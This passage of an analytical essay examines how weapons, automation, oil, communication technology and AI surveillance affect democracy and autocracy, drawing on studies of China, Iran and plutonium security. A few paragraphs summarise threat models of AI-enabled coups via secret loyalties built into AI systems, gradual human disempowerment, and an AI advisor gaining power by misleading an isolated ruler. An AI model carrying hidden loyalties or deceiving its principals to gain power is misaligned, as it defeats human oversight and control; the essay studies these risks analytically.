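Democracy spread instead. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* reports that the number of democracies more than quadrupled in the six decades after 1945. Its data come from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on democracy using the judgements of thousands of experts. *The rise of electoral democracy* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Rodés-Guirao, 2026) counts nine democracies at the end of the 1930s and 130 in 2015. It uses a separate dataset, the Lexical Index, which defines a democracy as a country with competitive elections in which almost all adults can vote.

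Democracy has declined since then. The figures below come from Herre and colleagues' *The world has recently become less democratic* (Our World in Data, 2022, updated April 2026) and Nord, Altman and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report.

| Measure | Peak | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, Lexical Index | 130 in 2015 | 117 |
| Democracies, V-Dem data | 95 in 2016 | 87 |
| Average liberal democracy score, each country counting equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10 percent lower, back to the level of 1995 |
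| Average liberal democracy score, weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30 percent lower, back to the level of 1978 |

The size of the decline depends heavily on India. V-Dem classifies the country as an autocracy and finds that 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies. The Lexical Index still classifies India as a democracy, and by that measure the world's population is split about evenly between democracies and autocracies. By either measure, there are far more democracies than in 1945.

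The decline began almost seventy years after Orwell wrote, when some important weapons were getting cheaper, so it is weak evidence that his prediction is coming true late. Ukraine and Russia now fight largely with small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, which by Orwell's rule should help ordinary people. The methods of today's autocratic governments don't fit the rule well either. Nord and colleagues find media censorship in 32 of the 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic and repression of civil society in 30, and neither method depends on expensive weapons.

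Another defence of Orwell's rule is that the dominant weapon after 1945 was the cheap rifle, which helped to end the European empires. But Orwell had named bombers and the atomic bomb as the weapons that would make subject peoples' prospects hopeless. If defenders can choose the dominant weapon afterwards, the rule can explain any outcome. Orwell was better at predicting relations between states. He foresaw nuclear powers that would avoid fighting one another and a "peace that is no peace".

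Costly weapons may have favoured despotism but been outweighed by other causes, such as rising incomes, American support and the collapse of the Soviet Union. A count of democracies cannot rule this out, but it does show that any such effect was too weak to use for forecasting.

The end of the mass army is a more direct test of the bargaining argument. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended the draft in 1973. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has held free elections ever since. None of these countries took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers, and dozens of others became democracies as the great powers' armies shrank. The best defence of the argument is that all of them still needed their people as workers and taxpayers. This explains why people kept the vote after conscription ended, but leaves open what would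 happen if governments stopped needing workers too.

### Automated armies and workforces

*Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, argues that industrial society gave ordinary citizens an unusual amount of leverage. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, and governments came to rely on mass taxation and mass armies. Each of these gave people something to withhold:

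- **Work.** In August 1980, strikes that spread from the Gdańsk shipyard forced Poland's communist government to allow an independent trade union.
- **Military obedience.** In the Russian revolution of early 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on firing at crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days.
- **Taxes.** In May 1832, British reformers threatened to stop paying taxes and urged people to withdraw their gold from the banks. The House of Lords passed the Reform Act the next month.

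An automated shipyard would keep operating during a strike. An autonomous weapon would follow orders to act against a crowd unless somebody had designed it to refuse unlawful orders. A government that drew its revenue from data centres would lose little if households stopped paying income tax. AI could also make it much cheaper to watch for organisers, which would reduce *R* and *p* further.

A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and government later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning,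 persuasion and hacking.

They recommend that developers make AI systems obey the law rather than one leader, and that outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties. But in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar pointed out that a company might use a secret loyalty to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them, and audits would remove that safeguard. Government supervision of AI companies could also make a coup by a company less likely but one by the government easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

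People could also lose their leverage without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government funded by oil has little reason to educate its people or keep them content, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to behave the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument beyond the economy. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. As AI takes over people's roles, each system may drift away from what people want without anyone intending it, and changes in one can weaken the remaining controls on the others. A company with automated staff, for example, could spend its profits on lobbying against the laws that restrain it.

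Von Knebel examines six conditions that may have helped democracies to arise or survive, including equality, the need for soldiers and skilled workers, success in war and better use of information, and concludes that large-scale automation could weaken all of them. In the most worrying economic case, inequality increases *C* because the poor majority would vote for higher taxes on the rich. Elites then resist redistribution, which increases both inequality and *C* further.

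The review also presents contrary evidence. Autonomous weapons may spread to rebels as well as governments, and some studies find that AI narrows pay gaps within occupations. Von Knebel largely leaves out democratic neighbours and earlier experience of political pluralism, considering them less central to the emergence of democracy. If these factors matter more than Von Knebel assumes, automation threatens democracy less.

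All of these claims concern what would tend to happen at a level of automation that no country has reached. Governments still draw much of their revenue from wages and depend on human soldiers and police. Von Knebel thinks large-scale automation is particularly likely within five to ten years, so a test of the claims could begin then. The argument will have failed if that automation arrives and established democracies keep changing their governments and taxing the owners of AI for decades afterwards.

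### Evidence from oil states

Oil states already give some idea of how governments behave when they don't depend on most people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He offered three explanations: oil lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, pays for the security forces, and makes a country rich without drawing people into the schooling and specialised jobs that help them organise.

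Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot show what oil did, because Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. In general they did not, and some results pointed towards more democracy.

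Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profits themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, letting the effect of oil differ between the two periods, and found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely in the later period.

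Haber and Menaldo were right to compare each country with its own past. But the bargaining argument is about where a government gets its money, so the decades in which governments themselves received the profits are a better test. Evidence from those decades supports the argument as a moderately strong tendency, but it comes from a fairly small number of countries, many of them in the Middle East.

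Oil seems to do more to preserve autocracies than to overthrow established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered a large oil field in 1969, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But established democracies with oil are not always safe. Venezuela held competitive elections for forty years from 1958 while depending largely on oil, then became an autocracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

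The comparison with AI is imperfect. Oil replaces taxes but not soldiers, officials or even oil workers. Iran was one of the world's largest oil exporters in late 1978, when strikes by oil workers halted its exports. The army declared itself neutral the following February, and the monarchy fell. A fully automated state would not have these weaknesses, so oil states may understate the danger. They may also overstate it, because governments own most of the world's oil reserves, whereas private companies with many shareholders own most advanced AI. A ruler would have to take control of those companies, or at least tax them, to gain the same independence.

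### Whether votes can outlast economic need

Pensioners are some evidence that voting can preserve people's influence when rulers don't need them as soldiers or workers. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet they are among the most influential groups in rich democracies, and pensions are one of the largest items in most of those countries' budgets. They have kept that influence by voting in large numbers. But they live among younger people who still work and who expect to draw pensions themselves one day. Nobody knows whether a whole population that neither worked nor fought could keep its influence by voting.

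Qureshi raised a similar objection with Hadshar, that people who had spent decades fighting for the vote would not tolerate losing it. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States would probably keep its elections, but she feared they would matter less. In her scenario, parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies that built them, and the candidates compete over who will pay the largest benefits. Voters grow richer and are content, while a small group decides on foreign policy and investment.

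This scenario is hard to test because it looks like a working democracy from outside. One partial check is whether governments still lose power through elections. Herre and colleagues find that 111 of 199 countries had changed their government through an election within the previous twelve years. Another partial check is whether legislatures pass laws that the largest AI companies oppose. A country could pass both tests and still have lost some control, but its elections would be hard to call meaningless. Hadshar also thought that AI might help large numbers of people coordinate, which would make the majority stronger than it is now.

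Broad ownership could replace some of the leverage that people would lose as workers. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. A country could do the same with shares in AI companies. But this income would depend on the government continuing to pay it. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents who disliked the decision could still vote the governor out, whereas the subjects of a Gulf monarchy, who also receive generous benefits from oil, cannot vote out their ruler.

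Acemoglu and Robinson's point about promises also applies to owners of AI. If they faced no pressure, they could offer everyone a comfortable income, perhaps at little cost to themselves, and withdraw it later. If the bargaining argument is even partly right, people would do better to secure ownership rights, and courts and legislatures that can enforce them, while governments still need their work.

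## Communication and surveillance from the printing press to AI

Rulers can repress opponents more easily when the police know who is planning what, and people can revolt more easily when they can find one another. Printing presses, radios, phones and the internet have affected both surveillance and organizing, and writers have credited the same technologies with opposite political effects.

### Print and radio

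The Marquis de Condorcet thought printing had made despotism unsustainable in the long run. In a history of human progress that he wrote in 1793 and 1794, he argued that tyrants could take over every school and still fail, so long as one free corner of the earth had a press. He was then hiding from France's revolutionary government, which was buying newspapers in bulk for its soldiers. Europe's presses had printed royal decrees as well as Luther's attacks on the pope, and after more than three centuries of printing, absolute monarchs still ruled much of the continent.

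Radio gave governments more control, because one station could reach millions of people who had no way to answer. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues, compares parts of Germany with good and poor reception and shows that radio's political effect depended on who controlled the stations. While the Weimar government was broadcasting political news in its own favour, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the same stations, radio won him votes in the March election and new party members afterwards.

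### The forecast that the internet would free people

In London in June 1989, days after Chinese troops had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, Ronald Reagan said that technology would make it ever harder for a state to control what its people knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Tide of Democracy Sweeping Over China, East Europe, Reagan Says* reported his prediction that "the David of the microchip" would bring down "the Goliath of totalitarianism", though he said this could take "years or even decades".

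In 1989, communist governments fell across eastern Europe within months. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to send in Soviet troops explains much more of this than computers do, since few people there owned one. The Chinese Communist Party survived, though China now makes most of the world's computers.

Bill Clinton applied the same idea to China. In a March 2000 speech supporting the country's admission to the World Trade Organization, he compared Beijing's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* treats the speech as the clearest statement of his theory that trade would eventually liberalise Chinese politics. In similar remarks that USINFO (2000) published in April, he said that liberty would spread "in part, by cell phone and cable modem", and that the number of internet addresses in China had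 grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year. The words "in part" make this a fairly cautious claim about a tendency.

China now has more than a billion internet users, and the Communist Party still governs. Clinton correctly predicted that internet use there would grow, but he was wrong that the government couldn't control it. The government filters foreign websites, holds companies responsible for what their users post, and makes people register under their real names. Because of these controls, nobody knows how an uncensored internet would have affected Chinese politics.

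The Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov attacked such forecasts in *The Net Delusion* (2011). The Internet Governance Project's *What is Evgeny Morozov trying to prove?* (2011) quotes him describing the delusion as a flawed assumption, "cyber-utopianism", combined with a flawed method, "Internet centrism". In his view, policymakers assumed that the internet favours the oppressed, and they started from the internet rather than from the country they wanted to change.

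One of his examples came from Iran. In 2009 a video of the death of Neda Agha-Soltan, who was shot during protests over a presidential election, turned world opinion against the government. But according to a review in The Brooklyn Rail (2011), state news sites also republished the protesters' pictures with unidentified faces circled in red and asked readers for names, which readers supplied.

Morozov also doubted that people want political information as much as Reagan and Clinton supposed. According to a Times Higher Education review of *The Net Delusion*, he pointed out that East Germans who could receive West German television preferred the soap operas to the news. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller had found that these viewers were, if anything, more content with their government than people around Dresden, where the signal did not reach. Morozov admitted that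 there was no good evidence about the internet's political effects in either direction, and he did not claim to have proved that it helps dictators.

### What researchers found about the internet and phones

Rød and Weidmann, in *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015), reasoned that dictators decide how far the internet spreads in their countries, so their decisions reveal what they expect from it. If dictators saw the internet as a threat, those most worried about public opinion should have held back its spread. Rød and Weidmann studied 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010, using a press censorship score from 0 to 100 to measure that worry.

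The governments that censored most were the keenest to expand the internet. When a country's censorship score was ten points higher, the share of its people online grew by an extra 0.38 percentage points the following year, after controlling for income, trade, civil war and population. That is sizeable, because on average only about 5 percent of people in these countries were online. Rød and Weidmann take this as evidence that dictators saw the internet as a tool of control. Dictators who were already good at censorship may also have felt safe enough to build it for economic reasons, and under either explanation they weren't very afraid of it.

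The same study found no clear effect of the internet on democracy. Between 2006 and 2010, nine of the autocracies with below-median internet use moved towards democracy and none moved away. Among those with more internet use, five moved towards democracy and six moved away. Some of these moves were slight or brief. The nine include Myanmar, which generals still ruled in 2010, and Mauritania, where soldiers seized power in 2008.

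The data also stop just before the Arab Spring of 2011, when protesters organised partly on Facebook and the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen fell. Only Tunisia became a democracy, and its president took most powers for himself in 2021.

There is better evidence that phones help people protest. The economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei compared small areas within African countries between 1998 and 2012, and summarise the results in Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*. Comparing places by phone coverage alone could mislead, because companies may put up masts first in cities, where protests are more common anyway. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used differences in lightning, which damages masts and slows the spread of coverage. Places with more lightning had about as many protests as others before phones arrived, so a later difference probably comes from the phones.

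Mobile phone coverage increased protests only during economic downturns. When economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was larger in undemocratic countries and where the state had captured the media. About half of it came from people learning more about the economy and the government, and half from people coordinating with one another. *From the web to the streets* (2017) found a compatible result for the internet, which made protest more likely in authoritarian states but not in democracies, where information already moved fairly freely.

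Manacorda and Tesei studied 2G phones, which were useful mainly for calls and texts. The next generation, 3G, brought video and social media. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access during the decade, which reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points (2.5 ÷ 0.39). A check using lightning gave the same result. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

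3G lowered approval of governments partly by spreading news of real corruption. When journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more suspicious of any government the papers implicated. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G made governments more popular. Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but did not reduce approval of the government.

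Mobile internet therefore usually lowers approval of elected governments, while dictators who censor it can avoid that loss. In 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. This difference doesn't necessarily favor dictatorship, because an elected government that loses support is voted out and the political order survives, while a dictator who loses support may be unable to leave office safely. Protest and distrust also don't amount to a change of regime, and none of these studies found that phones or the internet turned dictatorships into democracies or the reverse.

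### The argument that AI favours tyranny

By the time Guriev and colleagues finished their study, the popular forecast was that technology would help dictators. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari (The Atlantic, 2018), argued that democracies had beaten dictatorships in the twentieth century because they processed information better. The Soviet Union sent facts and decisions to one place, where nobody could deal with them all. AI can deal with them, and it generally learns more from larger collections of data. A government that ignored privacy and pooled everyone's medical and genetic records, for example, could get ahead in medical research. Centralizing information, once a handicap for dictators, might then become their main advantage. Harari was describing a tendency, and he thought that rules about who owns data could still change the outcome.

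This argument faces all the difficulties of computerised planning when applied to the economy. Its political version depends on whether AI makes people easier to rule.

In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) goes further than Harari. The early internet let anyone publish without permission and kept the intelligence in users' machines. The most powerful AI systems depend on data and computers that a few companies own, and these systems predict what people want and steer them towards it. Komaitis thinks the chance that AI will help democracy on balance is "effectively zero". He reasons that a closed network certainly won't protect democracy if an open one could not.

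The internet is an awkward precedent for Komaitis's argument. Its open design did not make societies free, which suggests that a technology's design doesn't determine whether a society is free, and that closed AI need not prevent it. AI is not uniformly closed either. Komaitis mentions open models that people can inspect and run themselves, but treats them as exceptions.

Claims that AI favours tyranny often run together four different uses of it: monitoring, censorship, persuasion and enforcement.

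Software makes surveillance cheaper by replacing human watchers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants in a country of 16 million, roughly one for every sixty people. Few states could afford that. Facial recognition software can follow people through a city with a much smaller staff, and a language model can read letters that the Stasi would not have had time to open.

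AI can also censor more selectively than a list of banned words. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up much criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead to protests. Making that distinction required many human readers, and a language model could make it for every post. Since 2023 China has also required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot can leave a forbidden fact out of its answer before anyone sees it. This kind of censorship is easier to undo when a company releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Early in 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to answer questions about Tiananmen Square.

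Censorship can work even when it is easy to evade. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for eighteen months, and reported in 2019 that access alone had almost no effect, because few students used it to read foreign news. The researchers also encouraged some of the students to read such news for a few months. Those students kept reading it afterward and became more critical of the government.

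Experiments show that chatbots can change minds in either direction. In a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. The chatbots shifted opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. But in 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. Dictators have an advantage in using chatbots to persuade because they can ban those that produce opposing arguments.

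Automated enforcement penalises people without an officer having to find them. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to board trains and enter public buildings. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes red for 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits. Some of these customers were planning to protest. The red codes stopped people from travelling but caused a national outcry, and the city punished five officials. In July, hundreds of depositors protested in Zhengzhou, and the authorities began to repay them.

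### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, provides the most detailed evidence on monitoring. It examines whether AI helps an autocratic government control its people and whether that government's purchases help the AI industry.

The data cover prefectures, the level of government below the province. They include 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports. The researchers also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that public security agencies had signed with facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

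Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. Roughly 18 more events in a prefecture (one standard deviation) led to about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Departments that had bought AI hired fewer officers a year later and assigned more of the new ones to desk jobs.

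It is harder to find out whether the technology worked. Troubled places buy more of it, so a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at how places responded to conditions that tend to set off unrest. They built a score from 18 weather measurements, such as thunder and visibility, combined with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day. They then estimated

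unrest = *a* + *b* × (weather score) + *c* × (AI) + *d* × (weather score × AI)

where AI is the amount of facial recognition that local police had bought by the previous quarter. If *d* is negative, the same weather produces less unrest where the police have more AI. With everything in standard deviations, *b* is 0.92 and *d* is −0.23. The table gives the results for three kinds of purchase.

| What the local government had bought | Effect of the weather score on unrest, with average purchases | The same, with purchases one standard deviation higher |
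|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Facial recognition and cameras for the police | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Police facial recognition reduced the effect by a quarter, and police facial recognition combined with cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Facial recognition in hospitals and schools made no significant difference, which suggests that the result was not simply due to better-run or more modern local governments.

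This evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. In the basic version, the estimate for facial recognition alone is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than most researchers use. Weather did not predict unrest well until the researchers combined it with unrest elsewhere, so the score partly measures how readily a place joins a national wave of protest. Because *c* is close to zero, prefectures with more police AI had about as much unrest as the others in average conditions. Prefectures with more of both AI and cameras had somewhat more unrest in those conditions, perhaps because the places most prone to unrest had bought the most. The study therefore gives stronger support for the claim that facial recognition reduced surges of unrest than for any claim about its usual level.

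The counts of unrest also come from news reports in China, which censors the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

In the second half of the study, Beraja and colleagues turn to the firms. They call a contract politically motivated if a public security agency signed it after a quarter with above-median unrest. In the two years after its first such contract, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Winning one of these contracts also raised a firm's chance of starting to export by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with firms that won other government contracts in places with similar unrest. Firms without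 contracts did not seem to suffer. The winners probably gained because police work gave them money and a great deal of data that they could reuse in other products.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads the government to buy AI, the purchases pay for better software, and the better software helps contain unrest. They don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. They note that democracies pay for useful inventions in a similar way, as the American military did with the internet. They cite imperial Germany and the Soviet Union as earlier autocracies that gained strength from innovation, though both regimes eventually fell.

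Evidence from China alone cannot show that AI helps autocracies more than democracies, because researchers would also have to measure what democracies gain from AI. China was also unusual in having both a large AI industry and a huge police apparatus before the study period began, and the data end before governments had capable language models.

### The ruler's problem of getting honest information

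The strongest argument against Harari's forecast is that frightened people hide what they think. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's secret police had informants everywhere, but he still didn't know how people felt. On 21 December 1989, he called a mass rally in Bucharest to show on live television that he had public support. The crowd, which officials had brought in, began to boo, and he fled the next day.

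Suppose a ruler's software finds 6 open critics in every 100 citizens. That could mean 10 in 100 oppose him and 40 percent of those keep quiet, or that 30 in 100 oppose him and 80 percent of those keep quiet. He can't find out which is true by monitoring more people in the same way. In the second case the country is much closer to revolution, because many silent opponents may speak up once they see others doing so.

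The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how well AI serves authoritarian censorship in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He trained software to censor Chinese social media posts and found that it was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. It did worst in a crisis, when people started saying what they thought. More data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but data from the uncensored internet abroad helped.

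Fear distorts what people say more than where they go. A man can praise the government on his phone while walking to a protest, and a camera will still record where he went. This may be why facial recognition helped contain unrest in China even if nobody there answered surveys honestly. AI seems to help rulers identify protesters more than it helps them estimate how many other people would like to join.

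Officials also hide information. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, local officials kept early cases out of it. Some dictators tolerate a little journalism to learn what their officials conceal. Rød and Weidmann cite work by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, who argue that a partly free press lets a ruler check on his own bureaucracy. But the same press reports inform everyone else. AI might reduce this dilemma by detecting false figures, but officials could use it to produce more convincing ones.

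### Whether autocrats can control AI, and who else uses it

Harari himself gave another reason for doubt in *Nexus* (2024). The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control the information that reached him, which for a while made Sejanus the real ruler. An AI system that advised a dictator could gain power in the same way, by misleading one isolated man. In a democracy, it would also have to get past courts, a legislature and the press.

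Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to autonomous AI as democracies are. Law judges persons who can form intentions and fear punishment. Autonomous AI can do neither in his view, so its actions are neither legal nor illegal, and governments that build their work around it will gradually lose control. The legal point does not by itself establish this loss of control, since a government can switch off a program without finding it guilty of anything, and can punish the company that runs it. Veitch is more convincing about dependence, because a state that has handed its policing and tax collection to AI might find switching it off very disruptive. That dependence would weaken both kinds of government and would not obviously favour either.

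Opponents of governments use AI too. In 2020 the Belarusian artist Andrew Maximov released a video showing how AI could identify masked riot police. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, got round a ban on his speaking by using an AI-generated copy of his voice to address an online rally. Two months later, candidates loyal to him won more seats than any other group, but he still lacked the support of the army and the courts. Rival parties formed the government, and he stayed in prison.

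Democratic governments also use AI to watch and police people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and the platform that police use to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang, in western China. The researchers found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Officials pooled data from separate agencies, for example, and ignored rules that required a human check. Splitting a system among many companies and agencies did not make it safe, because it left nobody clearly responsible. This counts against Komaitis's assumption that centralisation is the main danger. The study cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose their cases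 partly because each involved surveillance, predictive policing or control of information.

### Where AI-based repression works and fails

Repression with AI has gone furthest in Xinjiang. According to leaked government documents, the monitoring platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. AI helped to choose the victims, but the state still had to pay a great many people to detain and guard them. Xinjiang had advertised around 100,000 security jobs the year before.

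In the rest of China, the record is more mixed. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising as surveillance has grown. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and pollution because censoring complaints doesn't resolve them. In November 2022, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the government's pandemic restrictions, and some called for the Party to step down. The police later traced many of them through their phones, but the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

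Counts of dissent can rise even where surveillance works, because researchers may have become better at recording incidents, and there might have been many more protests without the cameras. Beraja and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since they found that AI reduced surges of unrest without ending them. Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that heavy surveillance may create discontent by reducing people's trust in the government. They cite research linking low trust to protest, but this does not establish whether surveillance lowers trust.

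Iran has had less success with enforcement. In 2023 its police announced that cameras would identify women who went out without a headscarf, and they began texting warnings and impounding cars. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities were also using drones and a phone app that let the public report women. Yet large numbers of women in Tehran now go bareheaded. Even with cameras to identify them, punishing hundreds of thousands of women would be politically risky, and the government has held back a harsher law for fear of more protests.

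Carrozza and colleagues worry most about countries that are not yet firmly authoritarian. China spent decades building its network of neighbourhood committees, local police and informants before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy cameras, facial recognition and content moderation software as a package, and they name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested countries. This is a plausible tendency claim, but their evidence covers what governments want to buy, not what happened afterwards. In China, cameras did little without the software, and the software worked alongside a large and obedient police force. A buyer without such a force may get less control than the seller promises. The equipment could still do harm later, because the next government could use any surveillance network already connected to the national identity database.

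## Dangerous materials and the fear of a police state

In the 1970s, critics of nuclear power thought that a democracy might have to build a surveillance network against its wishes, to stop terrorists from turning the fuel for its power stations into a bomb.

That fuel was plutonium. Ordinary reactors run on uranium too weakly enriched to make a bomb, but a large one also produces 200 to 250 kilograms of plutonium a year. The radioactive waste in spent fuel is so dangerous that a thief would need massive lead containers to carry it. Reprocessing separates the plutonium so that reactors can use it, and a thief could then carry enough for a bomb in a light, airtight container. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to make reprocessing routine. Breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they burn, would follow, since many experts expected cheap uranium to run out. Both supporters and opponents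 called this future the plutonium economy.

In *Plutonium Recycle* (1974), Speth, Tamplin and Cochran estimated that American plants could recover 1,700 tons of plutonium by 2000 and transport it in thousands of shipments. A piece the size of a softball is enough for a bomb. They expected the country to become "a more intimidated society with greatly reduced freedoms".

### How guarding plutonium could change a democracy

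The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supported nuclear power but called it a "Faustian bargain" in a 1972 article in Science. He argued that society would gain almost unlimited energy but would need unusually vigilant and long-lasting institutions. Plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, far longer than any government has lasted. Weinberg imagined a "nuclear priesthood", a technical elite that would guard the plutonium from one generation to the next.

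He was asking for durable institutions, which dictatorships do not reliably provide. The Soviet Union had plenty of plutonium and a large secret police, and it collapsed in 1991. The next year, a worker at a Russian laboratory stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can also be used to make bombs.

*Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975), a law review article, is the most careful account of the threat to civil liberties. It begins with the difficulty of keeping track of plutonium. No plant can measure its plutonium exactly, so the Commission allowed an error of 0.5 percent. A plant that handled ten tonnes a year could therefore lose 50 kilograms without raising an alarm, and a bomb needs less than ten kilograms. The Russian thief took so little each time that the loss fell within his laboratory's margin of error.

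Since plutonium accounting could not detect someone stealing small amounts over time, Ayres expected the authorities to investigate people instead. Congress had already let the Commission look into the "character, associations, and loyalty" of plutonium workers. At the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests that included questions about union membership, anti-nuclear activities and affairs with colleagues. If workers refused, the company moved them to menial jobs.

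Thieves might also come from outside, and a report to the Commission had recommended infiltrating groups that might try to steal plutonium. Ayres thought the courts would do little to stop such infiltration. American judges had approved all 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and all but five of 860 in 1972.

After a theft of plutonium, he wrote, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. Instruments could not detect well-wrapped plutonium from a distance, so the police would have to search whole neighbourhoods house by house, perhaps under martial law. Judges would hesitate to stop the searches if a mistake might destroy a city.

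Ayres made all this conditional on plutonium recycling. He accepted that the nuclear industry had operated for two decades without seriously threatening civil liberties, and he wanted the government to weigh the danger before it licensed plutonium fuel. A British royal commission under the physicist Brian Flowers warned in *Concerns About the “Plutonium Economy”* (Flowers, 1976) that an effective security service would have to infiltrate organisations and monitor members of the public. The commission was as careful as Ayres, and worried about what might happen "within the next fifty years", or by 2026, rather than in the next decade.

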